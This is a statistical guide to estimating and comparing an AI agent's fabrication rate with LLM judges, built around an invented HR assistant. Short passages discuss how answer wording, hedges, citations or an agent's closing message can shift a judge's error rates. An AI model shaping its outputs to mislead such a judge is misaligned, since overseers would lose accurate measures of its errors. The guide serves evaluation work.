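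A team can also find the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar pairs across peer reviews, redrew its papers and its classifier's error rates 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the corrected rates as the interval. If several queries concern each policy, the HR team could redraw whole policies, since errors on related queries tend to occur together.

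### Which labels to buy next

Specificity contributes far more uncertainty than sensitivity because most responses are clean. If the team's estimate of specificity is off by one point, the corrected rate moves by about 1.1 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by only 0.2 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) found that a more elaborate estimator behaves the same way. When failures are rare, a wrong assumption about false alarms biases the result more than a wrong assumption about misses.

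The next human labels should therefore be of clean responses. Labeling 60 more would narrow the interval from ±8.0 to ±7.4 points, while labeling 60 more fabrications would narrow it only to ±7.9. Running 400 more queries through the agent and the judge would narrow it to ±7.0 without more human labels, although someone would have to write those queries and check the gaps. Even with unlimited queries, the interval would be ±5.9 points, because the judge's error rates would remain uncertain.

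Lee and colleagues also give an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of labels. Translated to the fabrication convention, it is

fabrications / clean responses ≈ r/(1 − r) × √[(1 − Se)/(1 − Sp)].

For the HR judge, the ratio of fabrications to clean responses is 0.33, or about 50 to 150. The team's split of 60 and 140 is close enough. An even split would have widened the interval to 8.7 points either side. Because the rule requires rough estimates of the error rates, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten responses of each kind.

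Nobody knows whether a response is clean until a person has labelled it. If we look for clean responses only among those the judge passed, the judge's specificity will appear to be 100%, because the set will contain no clean responses that the judge flagged.

The team should instead choose which responses to label by something it knew before the judge scored them, such as the type of query. The HR team could have got the same mix by labelling responses to about 90 gap questions, which produce most of the fabrications, and 110 answerable ones.

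This assumes that the judge does equally well on both types of question. Suppose it never flags a clean response to a gap question, perhaps because nearly all of these are plain declines, but flags 11% of clean responses to answerable questions. Gap questions are overrepresented in the calibration set, so the team would estimate specificity at 0.917 instead of 0.90, and the corrected rate would be nearly 17% instead of 15%. The team can avoid this error by correcting each stratum separately and combining the results, if it has enough labels in each.

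### Starting from the human labels instead

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the fabrication rate that people found in a labelled sample, and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the main sample and on the labelled one:

estimate = human rate on labelled sample + (judged rate on main sample − judged rate on labelled sample).

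Suppose the HR team labels 200 more responses drawn at random from the same mix of queries as the main 400. People find 34 fabrications, or 17%. The judge flags 46 of the same responses, or 23%, but only 21.25% of the main 400. The labelled sample therefore probably contained slightly more fabrications than usual, and PPI lowers the human figure by 1.75 points to 15.25%. The judge's false alarms raise both of its rates equally on average, so they cancel out.

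A poor judge adds a lot of noise to this adjustment. PPI++, a tuned version of PPI, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ chosen to minimize the variance. At λ = 0 the judge has no effect, and at λ = 1 the method is ordinary PPI. The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give a best λ of about 0.38 for the HR judge.

| Method, with 200 random human labels | 95% interval with 400 judged responses | With unlimited judged responses |
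|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.8 points | ±5.7 points |
| Ordinary PPI | ±6.0 points | ±4.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points | ±3.7 points |

With 400 judged responses, the team would get a better estimate from the human labels alone than from Rogan–Gladen or ordinary PPI. PPI++ improves on that estimate, but only slightly.

### Why the two papers disagree

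Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. They prove that in large samples even ordinary PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

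The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were almost useless. Those from PPI++ were much narrower, at 0.27 to 0.30, but the usual formula gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26 for the same 41 to 49 human votes without a judge. So the experiment is good evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with a weak judge, but it doesn't show that a weak judge is worth using.

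Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it doesn't require a random sample of labels. It assumes only that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the test set. PPI also needs the judge's average error to be the same in both sets, and that error usually changes with the share of fabrications.

People found fabrications in 30% of the HR team's first calibration set, because the team had deliberately included many gap questions, and the judge flagged 32.5%. Ordinary PPI would give 30% + 21.25% − 32.5%, or 18.75%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 15%. Lee and colleagues also found that PPI was biased and Rogan–Gladen was not, in a simulation where half the test responses were correct but the share of correct responses in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%.

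Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are a random subset and leave other cases to future work, so the two papers don't contradict each other. A team that can choose at random which responses to label should use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is better suited to a calibration set with an unusual or unknown share of fabrications, provided the judge's error rates on that set also hold for the responses being measured.

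The HR team can also estimate the rate without the judge if it chose the 90 gap questions and 110 answerable ones at random within each stratum. It can weight the human-labeled rate for each stratum by that stratum's share of the test set, which is 20% for gap questions and 80% for answerable ones. This gives 15%, plus or minus about 3.3 points. It would be hard to get a better estimate from a single test of this size.

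A judge is more useful when it is more accurate and judges more responses. Lee and colleagues calculated when Rogan–Gladen with unlimited judged responses is more precise than estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.91 for Rogan–Gladen to be more precise at a true rate of 15%, and at least about 0.93 at 9%.

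None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, including Claude Opus 4.6, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks test how well a judge predicts which of two answers people prefer, so a team checking whether documents support an agent's claims has to measure its own judge on that task.

### When correction makes things worse

The variance formula divides by J², so a weak judge makes the corrected rate extremely uncertain. The table compares four invented judges on the same 400 responses, assuming a true rate of 15% and using the calibration set of 60 fabrications and 140 clean responses.

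| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Judged rate | Interval around the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.98 | 0.93 | 16.0% | ±4.5 points |
| 0.85 and 0.90 | 0.75 | 21.3% | ±8.0 points |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.40 | 36.0% | ±20 points |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 43.0% | ±43 points |

If the team uses either of the last two judges, it should improve the judge or rely on people instead. It should not use the raw rates, because they are more than double the true rate.

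Too few labels can also make the corrected rate less accurate than the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes this result, which comes from epidemiology. For the HR judge, the typical error of the raw rate is about 6.6 points, nearly all of it bias. Correction with 200 labels reduces the error to about 4.1 points, but correction with 20 labels in the same proportions increases it to roughly 10. The two rates are about equally accurate at around 50 labels. Even with fewer labels than that, the wide interval around the corrected rate reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow one around the raw rate.

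Lee and colleagues saw this happen when they ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts reproduced the human ranking in 86% of 100 random splits of the data. After correction with 10% of the data as the calibration set, this fell to 46%. With a 40% calibration set, correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%. Correction helped the other two judges even with the smaller set, raising Gemini 3 Flash, for example, from 0% to 37%.

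If a team can't get more human labels, it can rule out implausible error rates for the judge. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the latter within ranges based on the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces the variance. In their tests, the mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but they are too small to make up for a tiny calibration set.

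The Rogan–Gladen formula also gives a negative rate whenever the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its estimated false-alarm rate. Suppose a safety tool reduced the HR assistant's true fabrication rate to 1%. The judge would flag 43 of the 400 responses on average, but in more than a quarter of such tests it would flag fewer than 40. With 36 flags, the corrected rate would be −1.3%.

Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, warns that a negative estimate is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. A slightly negative estimate can be due to chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the judge raises false alarms less often on the test set than it did on the calibration set.

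Many analysts replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does whenever its classifier flags less than 3.2% of pairs. That threshold comes from only three false alarms in 94 pairs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. A team that reports zero should also report the upper end of the interval, so that readers don't conclude the agent never fabricates. The team should keep the negative value for further calculations, such as subtracting one arm's rate from the other's, because replacing it with zero would bias the result.

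Correction is impossible if the judge flags nothing, because the Rogan–Gladen estimate is then zero or negative for any judge better than chance. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the agent's automatic quality check failed none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check had never been connected to the judge's quality scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the check failed none of them.

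## Comparing the agent with and without the tool on the same queries

A corrected rate describes only one version of the agent, so the hypothetical HR team has to compare the agent with and without the safety tool to find out what the tool changed. The comparison is most precise if both versions receive the same 400 queries. The calculations here assume that every label is correct, which sets aside the separate problem of a judge whose errors differ between the two versions.

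### The paired replay

In a paired replay, the team runs every query through both arms and changes nothing between them except the tool:

1. Make a frozen copy of the document collection and have both arms search it.
2. Fix the model version, the instructions, the search settings and the temperature.
3. Run each query in both arms within a few minutes, in fresh sessions, and choose at random which arm goes first. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the change then affects both arms about equally.
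4. Keep every query in the comparison. If the tool times out on 15 queries, employees would have had no answer to them, so the team should count them under a rule it wrote beforehand.

The two arms may still receive different text, because a tool that makes the agent search again will fetch extra passages. Those passages are part of the tool's effect, so the team should freeze the collection but not the search results, and judge each response against the text its own arm received.

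If a tool only edits finished answers, the team can save one draft per query and compare it with the edited version, so any difference must come from the tool. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used this design, putting the same 916 saved answers through three repair methods and keeping the untouched answers as the control. If the tool acts earlier, for example by changing the instructions, the team has to run the whole agent twice, and some answers will differ by chance.

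To see how many results differ by chance, the team can run the agent without the tool twice on the same queries and compare the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model. A clear difference between two identical setups means something is wrong with the test.

### Why last month is a poor baseline

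Without the replay, comparing last month's fabrication rate with this month's, after the tool is switched on, can mislead the team because employees ask different questions each month. The hypothetical assistant fabricates mostly on gap questions. If these fell from 20% of queries to 10%, its overall rate would drop from 15% to about 9% even if the tool had no effect, and the team would credit the tool with the whole improvement.

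HR may also have added missing policies in the meantime, or the model may have changed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the EU, warns that changes on the provider's side can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. And if the team added the tool because of an unusually bad month, the next month would probably have been better anyway. (Assigning live users to the arms at random in the same month avoids most of these problems.)

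### A third arm with a trivial change

A tool that checks every answer costs money and slows the agent down, so the team should first find out whether a trivial change would work as well. If the agent has no instruction to decline, a third arm could add one line to its instructions: "If the documents do not answer the question, say so." This arm is worth including whenever the tool is expensive or slow, or works partly by giving the model instructions.

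Suppose that line alone lowered the hypothetical assistant's fabrication rate from 15% to 10%. The tool's 9% would be 6 points below the original rate, but only 1 point below the rate with the line, which is free to add.

The statistics need little change. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, compared three prompts on the same documents, first with Cochran's Q, which tests whether all the arms have the same rate, and then two at a time with McNemar's test, described below. For more elaborate designs, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to any number of models and to related questions.

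### Counting the disagreements

For each query, the invented HR team records whether each arm fabricated:

| Invented HR assistant, 400 queries | Fabricates with the tool | Does not fabricate with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricates without the tool | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Does not fabricate without the tool | 10 | 330 | 340 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The difference is (10 − 34)/400, or −6 points. All the evidence about its direction comes from the 44 queries on which only one arm fabricated, because the 26 on which both did and the 330 on which neither did contribute zero to the difference.

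If the tool had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 22 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the split of 34 to 10 is from that:

(34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 24² / 44 ≈ 13.1.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 13.1 or more would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for this split.

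The test doesn't show how large the improvement is. For that, the team needs an interval around the difference. If D is the share of queries on which the arms disagree, d is the difference and n is the number of queries, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

√[(D − d²)/n] = √[(0.11 − 0.0036)/400] ≈ 1.63 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.2 points on either side, so the 95% interval runs from about −9.2 to −2.8 points. The tool could plausibly have removed between about 3 and 9 fabrications per 100 test queries.

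If the team had treated the arms as independent samples, the interval would have been 4.5 points either side. Pairing narrows the interval because a query that is hard for one arm is usually hard for the other, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance. He subtracts one arm's score from the other's on each query and takes the standard error of those differences. This method gives the same answer here and also works for the penalty score.

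Comparing separate intervals for the two arms can mislead. The usual 95% intervals for a single rate are roughly 12–19% without the tool and 7–12% with it. They overlap slightly, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the tool made no clear difference.

The 10 new fabrications are worth reading individually. Some may be due to chance variation between runs, but a support check that rewrites answers can also introduce errors, which a total of 36 would not show.

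The version of McNemar's test above is an approximation, while the exact version calculates the probability of the split directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A 5% test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The exact test's false alarm rate averaged only 2%, which made it more likely than necessary to miss real effects. The approximation's rate sometimes exceeded 5%, but never exceeded 5.4%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value and had a false alarm rate that never exceeded 5%.

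The choice of test matters in close cases. In one medical example from Fagerland and colleagues, with 22 disagreements split 16 to 6, the exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.035. With the HR team's 44 disagreements, every version leads to the same conclusion. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the continuity-corrected version, which some software still uses by default. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library for comparing models, applies it when there are 25 or more disagreements.

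### The same comparison on live traffic

The 6-point difference applies only to the test set, so the team has to reweight the strata again for live traffic. Suppose the 44 disagreements divide as follows:

| Invented HR assistant | Only without the tool | Only with the tool | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 gap questions | 28 | 8 | −25 points | −39 to −11 |
| 320 answerable questions | 6 | 2 | −1.3 points | −3.0 to +0.5 |
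| Live traffic, 5% gap questions | | | −2.4 points | −4.2 to −0.7 |

The tool clearly helps on gap questions, but the evidence is weak for answerable ones, where results with and without the tool differed on only 8 queries. Since 95% of live queries are answerable, about half the estimated benefit on live traffic depends on those 8. A team that cares mainly about the live figure should test more answerable questions next. The last interval is a little too narrow because it was calculated as if the 5% share of gap questions were exact.

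### How many queries a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Teams often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which requires about

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d²

queries, where D is again the share of queries on which the arms disagree and d is the true difference.

| Share of queries on which the arms disagree | True difference | Queries needed |
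|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6 points | about 240 |
| 11% | 3 points | about 960 |
| 5% | 2 points | about 980 |
| 5% | 1 point | about 3,900 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of queries needed. The last row could apply to the comparison between the tool and the one-line instruction, though the company might reasonably decide that a difference that small isn't worth detecting. Miller's formula is slightly simpler and gives almost the same numbers, 232 instead of 240 and 973 instead of 980.

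Detecting the 6-point difference would have required about 460 queries per arm if each arm had received different queries. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) likewise found that when two language models are compared on a given test set, the power to detect a given difference rises with the share of items on which they agree.

The team can estimate D from a pilot of perhaps 50 queries, but should also try a higher value because a pilot that small is imprecise. It should choose d by asking what improvement would justify the tool's cost. Using the difference seen in the pilot is risky, because if the pilot overstates the difference by chance, the test will be too small.

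With 400 queries, a true improvement of 2 points, and outcomes that differ between the two versions on 5% of queries, the test would detect the improvement only about 43% of the time. Whenever it did, it would also overstate the improvement, because the observed difference has to reach about 2.2 points to be significant.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the tool has no effect. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models' answers when the supplied context was complete, incomplete, conflicting or missing. None of the differences in German were significant, but one interval extended about 25 points either side. With so little data, the test could have missed a very large difference.

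### Repeats of one query are not new queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so the team can collect more data by running each query several times. However, five answers about annual leave provide little information about how the agent answers questions on parental leave. The correct method is therefore to average the runs for each query in each arm, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error across the 400 differences.

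Suppose two runs of the same arm disagree on 3% of queries, the top of the range that do Rosario and colleagues observed. Miller's formulas then give these intervals for the HR assistant:

| Design | Interval either side of the difference |
|---|---|
| 400 queries, one run each | 3.2 points |
| 400 queries, five runs each, averaged | 2.8 points |
| 400 queries, five runs each, wrongly treated as 2,000 queries | 1.4 points |
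| 2,000 queries, one run each | 1.4 points |

Running each query more than once reduces only the noise within each query, and for this assistant most of the variation is between queries. Repeats help more if the agent's results on the same query vary a lot from run to run. In Miller's example of a test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second run cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

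Averaging over runs also means the result still measures how often an employee who asks once would get a fabrication. The share of queries on which the agent fabricates at least once in five runs can be interesting, but it is higher than that rate.

Lowering the temperature to make runs more consistent is a bad idea unless the deployed agent also uses the lower setting. Miller shows that doing so can change the average score. In his true-or-false example, a model that is right two-thirds of the time on average at the normal temperature is right three-quarters of the time at zero. Outputs can still vary at a temperature of zero depending on how the provider groups requests for processing, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

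The value of repeats also depends on what the team wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. With enough repeats, the team could measure performance on these 400 queries as precisely as it liked. But it wants to know how the agent will perform on the queries employees ask next, so its interval must also allow for the choice of queries.

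### Queries about the same document

Different queries can also be related, and statisticians call a group of related queries a cluster. If the 400 queries concern 80 policies, with five queries each, a badly scanned policy could cause five fabrications. Queries from one user can also form a cluster, because people return to the same problem in the same wording.

Miller measured how much clustering affects the standard errors of single-model scores on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large after he allowed for clustering. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

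For equal clusters of m queries, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the differences in a cluster. With five queries per policy and a ρ of 0.2, the variance is 1.8 times as large. The HR interval widens from 3.2 to 4.3 points either side, and the number of queries needed in the sample-size example rises from 240 to about 430. If ρ were 1, the 400 queries would give only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the interval would be more than 7 points either side, so the team couldn't rule out that the tool had no effect.

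The ordinary McNemar test assumes that the queries are unrelated, so it also overstates the certainty of the result when queries share a policy. A simple remedy is to resample whole policies, as for the corrected rate, and recalculate the difference each time. Adding policies helps more than adding queries per policy, so the team should spread new queries across many policies.

### Small sets and zero fabrications

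Such adjustments are still not routine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40–60% too small. Executive Gov, a trade outlet, reports that NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluations calls for standard errors or confidence intervals.

Researchers disagree about how to calculate the confidence intervals. Miller recommends the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a formula that relies on a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the share was lower with fewer questions. Resampling the questions at random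 didn't solve the problem.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software provides, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. For paired or clustered data, they recommend Bayesian models and supply code. The two positions are compatible for large sets, because Bowyer and colleagues concede that the familiar formula works with thousands of questions. The HR team's 400 queries are probably enough to use it for the overall difference. In the paired comparison, the number of disagreements also matters, and the 8 on answerable questions are far too few for the familiar formula to be reliable.

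The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when the sample contains no fabrications. If the team finds 0 fabrications in 100 queries, the estimated rate and its standard error are both 0%, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. But an agent with a true rate of 1% would produce no fabrications in 100 queries more than a third of the time.

The rule of three gives a better answer. If the true rate is p, the probability of no fabrications in n independent queries is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible rate is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

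(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the agent fabricates in 0 of 100 queries, its true rate could still be about 3%, and with 0 in 400 it could be about 0.75%. A team that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 queries with no fabrications. These figures are one-sided 95% limits, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for 0 in 100 is nearer 4%. The queries must be a random sample of the ones the claim covers. Related queries also provide weaker evidence, so 100 questions about 20 policies may be equivalent to far fewer than 100 independent ones.

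### Fixing the analysis in advance

Most teams will compare several measures, such as the fabrication rate, needless declines, coverage and response time. If a tool that has no effect is tested on five unrelated measures at the 5% level, at least one will look significant about 23% of the time. The team can avoid this by naming one primary measure beforehand or applying Holm's correction. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of m with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.0003, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first passes, because 0.03 is above 0.025.

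Chandrahas applied this correction to published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. He compared all 36 pairs of models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have been significant if tested alone with the usual formula. He had only overall scores, so he couldn't compare the models question by question, and a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

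Tuning on the test set causes a similar error. Many support checks block an answer whose score falls below a threshold. Suppose the invented HR team tries ten thresholds, none of which has any real effect, on its 400 queries and reports the best. If chance changes 3% of outcomes between runs, the best threshold will appear to lower the rate by nearly a percentage point on average. The International Network's guide calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but this would leave the team with only 80 to 120 test queries. The team would do better to work out how many test queries it needs and find separate queries for tuning, as the guide's footnote on absolute numbers allows.

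The team should write its plan before it sees any results. The plan should state:

- the query set, the number of runs per query and the unit of clustering
- the primary measure, the version of the test and the correction for other measures
- the treatment of timeouts and unclear labels
- the smallest improvement that would justify the tool, and the largest rise in needless declines that the company would accept
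- when the test stops

The limit on needless declines has to be set before the comparison because finding "no significant increase" doesn't rule out an increase. If the company would accept a rise of 3 points, the top of the confidence interval for the rise must be below 3 points. The stopping rule matters because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. A team that tests a useless tool after every 100 queries, and stops as soon as the result is significant, will wrongly find an effect about 13% of the time by query 400.

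*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* is a good model. Its researchers fixed five comparisons before calculating any outcomes, applied Holm's correction across them for each judge, and labelled a sixth as exploratory. A team that does this can still investigate surprising results, as long as it retests them on new queries before relying on them.

### An open workflow with five questions

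*How to diagnose where your RAG agent fabricates*, by Frank Brsrk, describes a workflow that anyone can copy for a paired replay. His agent answers questions about a restaurant menu. When asked what a customer with a severe nut allergy could eat, it listed as safe dishes whose descriptions didn't mention nuts, although the menu had no allergen labels.

The workflow sends each question to two copies of the agent that use the same model and retrieval, but only one has the tool. Four judge models from different developers then receive the two answers, labeled A and B, with the full retrieved text. Each judge scores both answers on five qualities and chooses A, B or a tie. Ordinary code adds up the results, so no language model can make up the totals. This is a sound basis for a comparison, though the post lists several weaknesses, including that one judge comes from the same model family as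 the agent.

The published run used five questions and produced 19 verdicts, because one of the 20 judge calls failed. Three of the four judges preferred the tool's answer to the nut allergy question. The tool's answer lost on a question about eggs in desserts, and the post attributes that loss to the scoring guide.

Five questions are too few to show much. Even if the tool had won on all five, the exact test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With four wins and one loss, p would be 0.375. The mid-p test would give 0.031 for five wins, but Fagerland and colleagues didn't check it with fewer than 10 pairs. The 19 verdicts don't help, because they concern only five pairs of answers. Treating them as independent would give a misleading p-value of 0.02 if the tool had won 15 to 4.

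The judges state preferences, so even a larger run wouldn't measure a fabrication rate unless the user instructed the judges to label each answer separately.

The post also promotes the tool it tests, Ejentum, and ends with an offer of a free key. For the nut-allergy question, the tool returned a short instruction that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The copy without the tool had "no special prompting", so the comparison can't show whether a fixed line in the prompt would have worked as well. Adding a third arm with such a line would be a cheap way to test this. Brsrk puts the cost of a ten-question run at $0.10 to $0.15, so running 240 questions through the two existing arms would cost about $2.40 to $3.60. Someone would also have to write the questions and check the judges.

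## When the tool changes the judge's errors

The paired comparison showed the true fall of 6 points because every label in it was correct. The invented HR team's judge, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 in both arms, would show the true fall multiplied by J, or 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points. This estimate understates the improvement but has the correct direction.

Even in this reassuring case, the judge's errors make the improvement harder to detect. If the judge errs independently on the two responses to a query, the 95% interval extends about 4.9 points either side of 4.5, so the team could no longer rule out that the tool has no effect. It would need about 960 queries to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, compared with about 240 if the labels were correct.

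The worse problem is differential judge error, which means the judge's error rates differ between the two arms. Running more queries doesn't help with this.

### An improvement that did not happen

Suppose the tool changes only the wording of the assistant's answers. The assistant still fabricates on 60 of the 400 queries, but the judge now catches 60% of the fabrications instead of 85%. It flags 36 fabrications and, as before, 34 clean responses. The judged rate falls from 21.25% to 17.5%, although the true rate is still 15%.

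Transported calibration would enlarge the false gain from 3.75 points to 5. In this method, the team corrects the new figure with the calibration set it already has, from the arm without the tool, to avoid labelling a second set of responses. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives (0.175 + 0.90 − 1)/0.75 = 10%.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a decomposition that explains both results. Write p₀ and p₁ for the true rates without and with the tool, J₀ for the judge's J without the tool, and ΔSe and ΔSp for the changes in sensitivity and specificity when the tool is added. In the arm with the tool,

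judged rate = (Se₀ + ΔSe) × p₁ + (1 − Sp₀ − ΔSp) × (1 − p₁).

Subtracting the judged rate of the other arm leaves

judged difference = J₀ × (p₁ − p₀) + δ, where δ = ΔSe × p₁ − ΔSp × (1 − p₁).

The first term is the true difference multiplied by J₀. The second term, δ, comes from the change in the judge's errors. In the example, the true difference is zero and δ is −0.25 × 0.15, or −3.75 points. Transported calibration divides the whole expression by J₀. This restores the true difference to its full size, but it also turns δ into δ/J₀, which is −5 points here.

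| Invented effect of the tool | True rate with the tool | Judged rate with the tool | Judged change | Change after transported calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer fabrications, same judge errors | 9% | 16.75% | −4.5 points | −6 points |
| Only the wording changes, sensitivity falls to 0.60 | 15% | 17.5% | −3.75 points | −5 points |
| Only the wording changes, specificity rises to 0.95 | 15% | 17% | −4.25 points | −5.7 points |
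| Fewer fabrications, specificity falls to 0.85 | 9% | 21.3% | +0.05 points | +0.1 points |

Every row is compared with an arm that has a true rate of 15% and a judged rate of 21.25%. A 5-point change in specificity distorts the comparison more than a 25-point change in sensitivity, because most responses are clean. In the last row, the specificity change completely hides a real 6-point improvement.

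When the true difference between two versions is small, a small change in the judge's errors can reverse the result. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which a new version produces good answers 2 points more often, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from it. The judge would then score the new version 0.25 points worse. Schultzberg adds that testing on more tasks makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

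### How a safety tool could change the errors

Safety tools are prone to changing a judge's errors because they change the features of an answer that the judge reacts to. If a tool adds hedges, the judge may excuse an invented claim because it follows "probably". If a tool adds citations, the judge may check a claim less carefully when a document's name is next to it.

Shortening answers can change a judge's error rates even if the judge treats every claim alike. Suppose the judge catches each unsupported claim with probability 0.6 and wrongly flags 1% of supported ones. The tool cuts the hypothetical assistant's answers from ten claims to five, and each fabricated answer keeps one of its two unsupported claims. The share of answers containing a fabrication is still 15%. But the judge now has one chance instead of two to catch each fabricated answer, so its sensitivity falls from about 0.85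 to 0.62. It also has fewer supported claims to flag wrongly, so its specificity rises from about 0.90 to 0.95. The judged fabrication rate would drop from about 21% to 13%.

A tool can also remove the fabrications that are easiest to spot. Suppose 40 of the 60 fabrications are obvious and the judge catches 95% of them, while 20 are subtle and it catches 65%. If the tool removes 24 obvious ones, the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.78, even though it would label each response as before. The effect on the rate is small here. The judged rate falls by 5.1 points, instead of the 4.5 it would fall if sensitivity stayed the same.

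It is hard to predict without testing which of these effects will be large. Li ran a randomised test in which language models judged whether a coding agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) had fixed a problem. Some of the judges' prompts also included the agent's closing message about its work. The message changed the rate at which the three judges accepted failed patches by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points, none distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against one kind of persuasion, but a short message beside a patch is quite different from a hedge or a citation inside the answer.

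### When the judge is also the filter

The extreme case is a tool that uses the judge to block bad answers. Suppose the hypothetical HR team's judge checks each draft, and the assistant declines whenever the draft is flagged. The judge flags 51 of the 60 fabrications and 34 clean responses, so the assistant replaces all 85 with declines. The team then scores the final responses with the same judge. If the judge gives the same verdicts and passes the declines, the judged rate is zero, but 9 fabrications remain and the true rate is 2.25%.

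This filter helped a lot, but the judge can't measure how much because it detects none of the remaining fabrications. Correcting the judge's results with the calibration from before the filter was added would give a fabrication rate of −13%, which is impossible.

Overlap can also make the team choose the wrong tool. Suppose a rival filter, built on an unrelated model, leaves only 3 fabrications. The judge would flag about 3 fabrications and 40 of the 397 clean responses, a judged rate of nearly 11%. The team would reject the better filter because its own filter had a judged rate of zero.

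In practice, the judged rate after such a filter would probably be slightly above zero, because language models don't always repeat their verdicts. When Li had three judges score the same patches again, they gave the same verdict as before 88–92% of the time.

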